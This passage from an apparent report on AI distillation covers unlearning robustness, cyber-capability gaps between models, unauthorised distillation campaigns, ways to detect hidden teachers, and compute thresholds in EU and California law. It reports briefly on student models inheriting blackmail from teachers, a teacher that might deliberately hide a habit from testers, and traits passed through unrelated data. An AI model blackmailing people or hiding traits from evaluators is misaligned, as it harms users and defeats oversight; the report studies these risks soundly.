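In the main experiment, which had no oracle to imitate, Lee and colleagues pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another with 300 million parameters on arithmetic and English text. They used three standard methods to make the first model forget Korean and the second forget multiplication and division. The most successful method trained the models to make their predictions about the unwanted material as uncertain as possible. The probability the first model typically assigned to the correct next Korean token fell from about 3% to about 4 in a million, while its English barely changed. The second model's accuracy fell from 87% to about 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

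They then distilled each of these models into a new one of the same size and tried to restore the missing skill. To do this, they fine-tuned for 500 steps on the forgotten material. For Korean, that was about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of what the original model was trained on. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates and kept the result that was best for the attacker. The models that had only been through unlearning recovered quickly. The distilled students learned far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on the material. An attacker with enough data could still teach them Korean, but would have to do it nearly from scratch.

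How well the student resisted retraining depended on how thoroughly the teacher had unlearned the unwanted skills. After one unlearning method, the arithmetic teacher scored 62% on the skills it was meant to keep and 7% on those it was meant to lose, and its student was less resistant to retraining.

### The cost of a fresh student

Distilling into a fresh student took as many training steps as the original pretraining, plus the cost of running the teacher. Unlearning itself took between 10 and 500 steps. For a company that already plans to distil a smaller model from scratch, forgetting therefore adds almost nothing to the bill. Lee and colleagues also propose a cheaper version, which damages the teacher's parameters instead of discarding them:

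θ(student) = (1 − α) · θ(teacher) + α · β · N

N is random noise and β sets its strength. When α is 0, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and as α approaches 1, almost nothing of the teacher's parameters remains. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the student on the teacher's outputs. More damage makes the forgotten skill harder to restore but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the student resisted retraining as well as a model pretrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation. The researchers needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would have required checking all of it.

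The results were weaker on a real model. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge tested by WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for expertise in biological weapons and cyberattacks, from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The method made the knowledge harder to restore, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. Other ways of protecting the unlearning offered a similar trade-off. The heavier damage that had worked on the small models lowered the MMLU score to 25%, the same as guessing.

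The researchers blame a lack of training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google used to pretrain it, while the small models needed about 20–35% of their pretraining data to recover from the heavier damage. This explanation is plausible, and a large developer would have the data and computing power to test it. But nobody seems to have published such a test, so the strongest evidence still comes from models thousands of times smaller than Maverick.

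The method also works better with some training targets than others. Lee and colleagues' students trained on both Korean and English text but learned little Korean, because the loss compared their outputs only with those of a teacher that had forgotten Korean. With a mixture of soft and hard targets like Maverick's, the students would have learned Korean from the text itself. To keep a student from learning dangerous text this way, a developer would have to drop the hard targets for that text or remove it from the training data.

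Codistillation trains the teacher and student together, which leaves no time to finish the teacher and remove a capability from it before it teaches. The specialist teachers that became common in 2026 usually teach a student that has already been pretrained. If that pretraining included the dangerous material, a teacher that lacks the knowledge can suppress it in the student but probably can't remove it. A student trained from scratch also shares no starting point with its teacher, so skills are less likely to pass to it through unrelated text the way they did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

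### An ignorant teacher for a knowledgeable student

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *Can Native Safety Travel?* Their teacher was a *Deep Ignorance* model pretrained without the filtered biology text, and their student, Zephyr-7B, had been through ordinary pretraining. They used on-policy distillation to train the student to continue text on the subject as a model without that knowledge would. They compared the resulting model with one produced by RMU, a standard unlearning method, and then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics.

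| Model | Hazardous biology score before mathematics training | After | Average general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher that never read the material | 24.6% | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Zephyr, distilled from that teacher | 31.3% | 32.0% | 51.4% |
| Zephyr, with ordinary unlearning (RMU) | 28.1% | 36.3% | 56.9% |

Ordinary unlearning removed more biology knowledge at first, but some of it came back during unrelated mathematics training. The distilled student's score barely changed, but the student lost more of its general ability.

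Training on mathematics is a much milder test than the attacks in Lee and colleagues' work. Someone who deliberately retrained the distilled Zephyr on biology might restore the knowledge quickly, because its parameters had once held it. Shang and colleagues' work on refusal gives some support for this. They used a teacher whose pretraining data had been rewritten for safety to teach a student to refuse harmful requests. The student kept its refusals better than a conventionally trained model when at most 10% of the later fine-tuning data was harmful. From 20% upwards this advantage disappeared, although the teacher kept its refusals much better.

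### Holding back specialised training

A developer can also choose not to train the public model in the dangerous skill, and rely on general training not to teach it. According to its system card, Claude Opus 5 was not deliberately trained on cybersecurity tasks, so whatever skill it has probably comes from general improvement. The last column of the table gives the share of the gap between Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and its restricted Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

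| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

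In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find flaws in open-source software by itself and exploit them. In the Firefox test, it is given known crashes and has to turn one into a working attack, with the browser's outer layer of protection removed. Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but clearly worse at turning them into working attacks. But Anthropic rates the two as comparable at AI research and development, and Opus 5 matches or slightly beats Mythos 5 on the automated chemistry and biology tests.

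The table also shows how much hacking skill came with general ability. Opus 4.8 completed two exploits on ExploitBench, and Opus 5 completed 99 without any deliberate cyber training. Leaving out specialised training may have kept Opus 5 behind Mythos 5, but it didn't prevent a large improvement over Opus 4.8.

UK AISI found an even smaller difference. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Opus 5 completed one network attack from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. On a network with some basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model, although on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5.

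These results are consistent with Anthropic's. The simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get far by being patient and well organised. Writing a new exploit for a modern browser takes much more specialised skill. Whatever separates the two models therefore seems to protect well-maintained software more than it protects badly run networks, which many organisations have.

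It is also unclear whether specialised training explains the gap. Anthropic's cyber results don't show whether Mythos 5 had such training. Mythos 5 is also the more capable model overall, so some of its lead may come from being larger or better trained in general.

With Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing the model's cyber capabilities during training. It describes no such attempt in its account of Opus 5's cyber skills, and it hasn't said that a Mythos model taught either model. The comparison shows that one company can build two models with similar general ability and different hacking ability, but it can't show that distillation from Mythos would preserve that difference.

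### Facts, skills and retraining

Filtering removed nearly all the tested knowledge of biological threats but only a little of Kimi's hacking ability. Timing explains part of this, since one developer filtered the pretraining data and the other apparently filtered later. The subjects also differ. Dangerous biology depends heavily on particular facts, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily work them out, though it might look them up if it has web access. Exploiting software depends more on reading code, forming hypotheses and trying again after a failure. Developers want their models to have these skills, so they can't filter out the data that teaches them without making the product worse.

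Such a gap is easier to maintain when the developer keeps the weights private. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Opus 5 that block requests for help with attacks but allow users to look for flaws in source code. A user who gets past the classifiers still gets a model with weaker exploit skills than Mythos 5, and can't freely retrain it to improve them.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, so anyone with enough hardware can train it on the material the company left out. The uncut version reached 90.5% with the same design, and the released model already has most of the necessary skill. Closing the gap would probably take far less training than Moonshot needed to get from 33% to 81%. The main obstacle is the model's size. It has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so most individuals couldn't retrain it, but a well-funded group could.

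## How a released student spreads the teacher's abilities further

Outsiders can retrain a published model like K3.1 Pro, copy it, or use it to teach models of their own. An ability that an internal teacher passes to one released student can therefore end up in models that the teacher's developer has never heard of.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Meta's licence for Llama 4 lets most people copy, modify and redistribute Maverick free of charge. The main exceptions are companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released it, and those based in the European Union. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned using the models' answers to improve any other language model. The Llama 4 licence allows this, but developers who distribute a resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". The licence therefore lets other developers pass on whatever Maverick learned from Behemoth.

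The naming rule makes derivatives easier to find when their makers follow it. Nobody can count private derivatives, because a company that retrains Maverick for its own use doesn't have to tell anyone. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and demand that the user delete the files, but it can't delete them itself.

If a developer discovers after release that the student has inherited a fault, a company that runs the student on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. Meta could publish a corrected Maverick, but the old one would keep working on every machine that has it.

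An exact copy of Maverick keeps all of its abilities, and a fine-tuned copy loses only what the new training overwrites. A separate model that learns from Maverick will probably miss some of what Maverick can do, just as Maverick missed some of what Behemoth could do. Open weights make this kind of learning more efficient, because anyone who runs Maverick can read its full probabilities and use them as soft targets. At one byte per parameter, Maverick takes up about 400 gigabytes, which is too much for a home computer but fits on a single server with eight large GPUs.

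### Students that become teachers

In one fairly complete chain, DeepSeek's specialist models taught DeepSeek-V4, and CTGT then used text from V4 Flash, the smaller V4 model, to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B. CTGT needed no access to the specialists. But little of what the specialists had learned may have reached GPT-OSS-120B, since it did just as well without V4 Flash as its teacher.

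Other American developers use Chinese open-weight models as teachers on a much larger scale. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely students of Chinese models, and the Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, which Thinking Machines pretrained independently but began fine-tuning with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

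Sequoia, an investment firm, points out that Thinking Machines could legally learn from Kimi, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the same use of their models' answers. If Chinese developers trained their models on American ones without permission, as US agencies allege, some abilities have gone from American companies to China and back. American companies also copy each other directly. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

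### Copying a model through its answers

A company can prevent exact copies of a student by keeping its weights private, but anyone who can query the student can still train another model on its answers. The Frontier Model Forum calls this adversarial distillation when it is unauthorised, and in February 2026 described it as a growing concern. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's rules have also prohibited indirect teaching since 20 November, so users may not have its models write tasks, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace them.

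Most figures on the scale of unauthorised distillation come from the targeted companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Faisal's *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (2026), Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspected exchanges by September. The second figure may include weaker cases, so the twelvefold difference is not a reliable measure of how much copying grew.

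OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a campaign that began in early July. At its peak, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 requests over two days, though this is the number of attempts, not successes. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot. The company now bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

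US government agencies make the broadest accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of its details can't be right, since it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either was released.

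China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was common practice worldwide, Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state newspaper Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

When one company blocks copying, some of it seems to move to other companies' models. In December 2026, The Information reported in *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* that many Chinese developers had turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their controls. According to Faisal's account of that report, the gains from Gemini have been limited so far. OpenAI and Anthropic report large improvements in their defences, but Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences fail once the copier trains the student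 further.

### How much the copying contributes

Unauthorised copying may achieve little, partly because outsiders lack the teacher's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's February figures, notes that commercial services don't reveal enough for distillation in Hinton and colleagues' sense, so outsiders can only train on text. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges in those figures, which Interconnects considers too few to have had much effect on DeepSeek's next model.

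The other two companies collected far more. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, and Moonshot had 3.4 million. Interconnects estimates that together these came to 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The SFT dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens, so the two companies collected enough text to improve a model considerably, if the copier can make good use of it.

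The success of DeepSeek-R1's six students shows that text can be enough to train a student without the teacher's probabilities. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) recounts that DeepSeek filtered R1's solutions for correctness and readability. DeepSeek needed only about a sixteenth as many solutions as the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. But R1's students were trained on its full reasoning, which companies like OpenAI hide, and training on summaries improved OpenAI's own test student less on most of its tests. Missing probabilities therefore seem to be a smaller obstacle for outsiders than missing reasoning.

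A better reason for doubt is that copied text provides only part of a modern model's training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that such text mainly gives a model a good start, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to reason even without that start. It trained an early reasoning model from a base model with reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly.

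In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert agrees that distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has grown. Lambert expects it to help most when a developer moves into a new field, such as advanced physics problems, and needs good examples to start from. Lambert also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble using the strongest models in their training. If that is generally true, outsiders may lose less than expected when a company withholds its best model.

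The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell from outside how much a teacher contributed. The US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers think the accusation lacks evidence. Even if Moonshot did collect the data, it may have made little difference to the finished model.

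Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a US official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

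The documents show that copying is common, but some of the projects they describe are small. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. The public evidence supports the insiders' view better than the official's, because it shows that copying saves time and money but not that Chinese developers would have fallen far behind without it.

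Copying could matter a great deal for a particular dangerous skill, even if the average effect is modest. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the model and how often.

### What hiding the first teacher still achieves

When a company offers only the student, outsiders can copy only what appears in its outputs. If the student can't turn a browser flaw into a working attack, no number of queries will produce such an attack to train on. An outsider who wants that skill has to develop it or find another teacher. This protection weakens as the gap between teacher and student narrows, and the gap may be very small for specialist teachers.

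Each further round of distillation can also lose some of the teacher's ability. If every student kept 90% of its teacher's score on some test, a student's student would keep 81% of the original score and the next one 73%. Rare knowledge would probably be lost faster, because an outsider sees only the facts that come up in the teacher's answers.

Each new developer can avoid these losses by adding its own training. A White House memorandum of April 2026 asserted that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. A developer can copy a rough version of a skill from a public student and then improve it with reinforcement learning, without access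 to the unreleased teacher.

Later students can also inherit bad habits, possibly in a weaker form, as Nemotron did with Gemma's blackmail in Conmy's experiment. The original developer has no control over whether anyone tests for these habits or corrects them.

### How long the delay lasts

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and by June it was selling a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. The public waited about two months for this level of general ability. The wait for the most dangerous skills was longer because Fable 5's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks. A two-month delay is still useful if the organisations with early access use the time to repair their software.

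In the first part of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate dates from May, before Fable 5 went on sale, so the gap may have widened since.

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This comparison differs from one between open and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

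Open models can lag much further behind in one skill than they do on average. Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench, which suggests that open models were further behind in hacking than in general ability.

These estimates also measure only how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. A company deciding whether to withhold a model needs the second figure, which is harder to estimate because it depends on future computing power, staff and methods. If open models were four months behind in May, they would not necessarily match May's best closed model by September.

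As a rough guide, if a company restricts a model for two months and open models match it four months after its public release, the ability becomes freely available after six months. The restriction could account for at most two months of that delay, and some of those two months would have been needed anyway for open developers to train a comparable model.

Limited computing power probably causes more of the delay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with little computing power are unlikely to find new methods faster than companies with a lot. It notes that modern language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how models improve with size and data) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports an internal warning at Moonshot that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing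 power abroad. That would add at least six months to each generation, which is at least three times as long as the public waited for a Mythos-class model.

The two causes are connected, because a developer that collects another company's answers is using that company's computers to produce its training data. Hiding a teacher therefore most harms developers with few chips of their own. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that delaying or restricting models like Mythos and Fable would temporarily set back some Chinese companies, with independent ones suffering most and large technology companies finding other sources of data.

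Restricting a teacher doesn't slow developers who reach the same ability on their own. In October 2026, six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Google initially offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders, presumably because that model was also good at hacking. Any company with enough computing power and skilled staff could eventually build a model with the same ability, and might publish its weights.

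## What outsiders can learn about a hidden teacher, and what the law requires

### Is it enough to test the student?

Outsiders arguably don't need to examine the teacher, because people use only the student, and a test of the student measures whatever it inherited. A flattering answer does the same harm whether the student learned to flatter from an unreleased model, web text or its own reinforcement learning.

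Testing the teacher can also give the wrong answer about the student. Google DeepMind's student models blackmailed more often than their teachers, while Conmy's small Qwen student learned almost no blackmail from Gemma. So neither a good nor a bad result for Behemoth would have established how Maverick behaves.

This is a good reason to insist on testing the student, but testing may not be enough, because testers mostly look for traits they already know about. The DeepMind team knew to look for date confusion because Gemini already showed it. Few people would otherwise think to test a new model for it.

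Rare habits are another difficulty. If a habit appears with probability r in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n test conversations is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a habit appears once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 tests have about a 10% chance of catching it. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests. A product with 100 million conversations a day would show the habit about 10,000 times a day.

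Testing the teacher can help testers find the habit in the student. If the teacher shows it once in 100 conversations, 300 tests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. Testers can then write prompts meant to provoke it in the student. This fails if the student shows the habit more often than the teacher, or if the teacher deliberately hides it. But it takes little effort and gives testers leads they couldn't get from the student alone.

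Ordinary tests of a student with open weights are also incomplete because they measure only what the model does as released. Retraining can quickly bring back a skill that a model no longer shows, as it did in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment. Testers therefore need to try retraining an open model as well as questioning it.

Finding out where a trait came from takes even more access. Conmy could compare a student before and after distillation, and compare both with the teacher, because all the models were public. Nobody outside Meta can do this for Maverick and Behemoth. The origin of a trait matters less to users than the trait itself, but it matters to whoever has to fix it. The best-tested remedy is to replace the teacher's answers with another model's, and if a fault came from the teacher, its other students may have it too.

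If a regulator could require tests of only one model, it should choose the student. But a developer that has both models has little excuse for testing only one.

### Working out who the teacher was

When the developer doesn't name a teacher, outsiders can look for its traces in the student's writing, because language models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences were still detectable after another model had rewritten or translated the text.

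That experiment identifies the author of a text, which is easier than identifying the author's teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues attempted the latter in *Who Taught You That?* (2025), using student models trained to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions. Counting the words and phrases that student and teacher shared was unreliable, but comparing their grammatical patterns worked better. A student tends to reuse the sequences of parts of speech that its teacher often uses, such as adjective, noun, preposition, even when it fills them with different words.

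Both methods choose from a fixed list of candidates, and researchers need text from every candidate to build the classifier. The methods are therefore useful for catching a company that secretly copied a public model, but nearly useless for identifying an unreleased teacher, which can't be on the list. At best, if the hidden teacher writes like a public model from the same company, the classifier might name the right company but the wrong model. That wouldn't be good evidence of distillation, because a company's models resemble each other anyway.

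Asking a student model who it is is an even less reliable way to identify its teacher. The experiment on self-identification showed that a model may occasionally call itself Claude without having learned from Claude, and that training on Gemini's or DeepSeek's answers may have almost no effect on what a model calls itself. A developer can also delete the teacher's name from the training data.

These methods have not settled even the dispute over Kimi K3, where the alleged teacher is a named public model.

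### Reading traces inside the model

With access to a model's weights, researchers can look at its internal activations instead of its text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that compares a model before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text with no connection to the fine-tuning, and recorded the activations in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position j they then averaged the difference:

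δⱼ = (1/N) Σ (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

Here h is the list of activations and N is the number of texts. This average difference pointed clearly to the subject of the fine-tuning, although it should be close to zero if fine-tuning had changed the model only on that subject. One can see this by inserting the difference into another prompt and looking at which words the model then predicts, or by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes.

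One test model was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as Cloud and colleagues describe. The words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely predictions. When the difference was added to its activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about "a cozy cat coffee". The trait was easy to detect in the student, although no filter could have found cats in the numbers.

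The researchers then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it work out what each of 33 models had learned. The models were from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, others bad advice or a secret word. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, the agent did more than twice as well at naming the general subject and was over 30 times better at finding specific details.

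Real distillation lacks most of the conditions that made these traces clear. Each model had trained on a single narrow subject, and when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the training data, the traces mostly disappeared. The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, and warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. A student that learns from a teacher on a million varied prompts would probably show much fainter traces.

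The method also needs a copy of the model from before distillation. Maverick learned from Behemoth during pretraining, so there was never a finished version of Maverick without Behemoth's influence. The method works better for specialist teachers, because their student already exists when they start teaching it. A developer could save a copy of the student just before the teaching starts and compare it with the result. Outsiders can sometimes compare a published base model with the finished one, but the difference reflects all of post-training, not only the teachers' influence.

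### What developers publish

Outsiders can't reliably detect a hidden teacher, so they depend on what its developer publishes, and how much developers publish varies widely. Mythos Preview has a long system card despite its restricted release. Meta's model cards cover Scout and Maverick, but there seems to be no safety report on Behemoth.

Even a thorough system card may leave out how the developer made the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes a passage in which Anthropic credits the model's unusually large gains to human research but calls the details too sensitive to publish. External reviewers received more detail. Companies have the same commercial reason not to disclose details of their teachers, since a list of specialists and their training tasks would reveal much of how the final model was made.

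In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to reveal a little about their unreleased models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well the company's models, including an unreleased one, predicted text after pretraining. He proposed that companies use this measure to agree on limits for new models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Kaplan's chart includes three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's overall measure of ability.

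Any of these models could be a teacher, but neither company has said so. Outsiders can learn from the charts that the models exist and roughly how strong they are, but not how they behave.

Pretraining loss, the measure in these charts, would also be a poor guide to what a model can teach. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of how to write code and solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. A specialist teacher gets its skill from reinforcement learning, so a limit based only on pretraining loss would miss the skill that the teacher passes on.

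### What the embedded assessors can see

Outside assessors with access to a company's internal systems could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Taken literally, that includes internal models and the records of how Anthropic used them. An assessor with this access could test a teacher, read the data it generated and compare the teacher with its student.

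The published work has had a different subject. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. That overlaps with distillation, since a model can help build the next one by writing training data. But a finding about the pace of research doesn't show what habits a released Claude model picked up from an internal one.

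The report also shows that the details of such a finding might be redacted. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Details of which model taught which, and how, would fit that description well. The arrangement does let METR tell readers that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them.

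OpenAI announced its own agreements with outside assessors in November 2026. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, which determines whether it can examine an internal teacher. Assessors at both companies could probably study the question if they chose to and the company cooperated, but there is no public sign yet that any of them has.

### Laws that count computation

Legislators, like outside researchers, cannot see most models, yet they have to decide which ones to regulate. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a guide from the American think tank Third Way, explains that laws usually define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but distillation makes it hard to decide which operations to count.

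Suppose a student with 200 billion active parameters and a teacher with 1 trillion are each trained on the same 50 trillion tokens of text, and the teacher also processes all the student's text to supply soft targets. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token for training and two for a forward pass, which gives these totals.

| What counts | Operations for this part | Running total |
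|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Running the teacher over the student's text | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

American state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The student is below it if only its own training counts, and above it if running the teacher counts as well. Distillation could instead have the teacher write 2 trillion tokens of text for the student to imitate. That would take only 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the total would stay below the threshold even with the teacher's writing included, though the student might still learn a great deal.

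### The European Union

Third Way gives the threshold in the EU's AI Act as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses a systemic risk, and requires its provider to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The example student is itself above the European threshold, so its developer has these duties however the law treats the teacher.

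For smaller students, it matters how compute is counted. The Act's preamble says the total includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The compute a teacher uses to generate text for a student therefore counts. Soft targets aren't text, but producing them is plainly meant to improve the student, so it probably counts too. The preamble doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. One could argue that this counts if the teacher is a specialist that exists only to teach, but it would be odd to count all of it if the company also meant to sell the teacher.

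Counting a teacher's computation toward its student's total could put a model like Llama 4 Maverick over the European threshold. Maverick took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well below the threshold. Running its teacher, Behemoth, over Maverick's training text would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which alone exceeds it. But Meta reused predictions that Behemoth had to make anyway during its own training, so a regulator would have to decide whether the same computation can count for two models. The question never came up in practice, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, four months after Meta released Maverick.

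A teacher model that stays inside the company is mostly outside the scope of the EU AI Act, because the Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The preamble also exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, provided that this use doesn't affect people's rights.

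That exemption also allows the opposite argument. A company that distils its main product from an internal teacher could hardly have made the product in the same form without it, so the teacher is arguably essential. The exemption more naturally concerns models that a service relies on while it runs, but no court or regulator seems to have ruled on this.

The Act may help outsiders more through its rules on training data. Providers must publish a summary of what they trained a model on, and the European Commission's template for it includes a section for identifying the models that generated any synthetic data. If companies fill this in carefully, it could become the best public record of which models were used to train others. Readers would learn no more from a vague answer than they do from Anthropic's phrase about "other models".

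### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the official definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data.

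In California, a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model even if nobody outside the company ever uses it, because the legal definition doesn't mention release. Its developer is therefore a frontier developer, and the strictest duties apply if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Such a company has to assess the risk of catastrophe from using its frontier models internally, and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company proposes, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Using a teacher to write training data is presumably internal use, so an assessment could cover what the teacher passes on. But the law addresses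 catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large financial damage. It would cover a teacher that passed on the skill to attack power grids, but probably not one that passed on a tendency to flatter or censor.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report internal risks to the state but exempts those reports from public records requests, so the public doesn't see them. According to another National Law Review article, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It doesn't have to publish one for a teacher it never deploys.

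Whether the example student needs one depends on how it learned. If it started from random parameters and imitated text, its own 6 × 10²⁵ operations keep it below the threshold. If it learned from soft targets, the teacher may have run alongside it throughout training, and it would be reasonable to count the teacher's 10²⁶ operations as part of the student's training run. That argument would be much weaker if the company had saved the teacher's predictions beforehand, even though the student would learn the same things.

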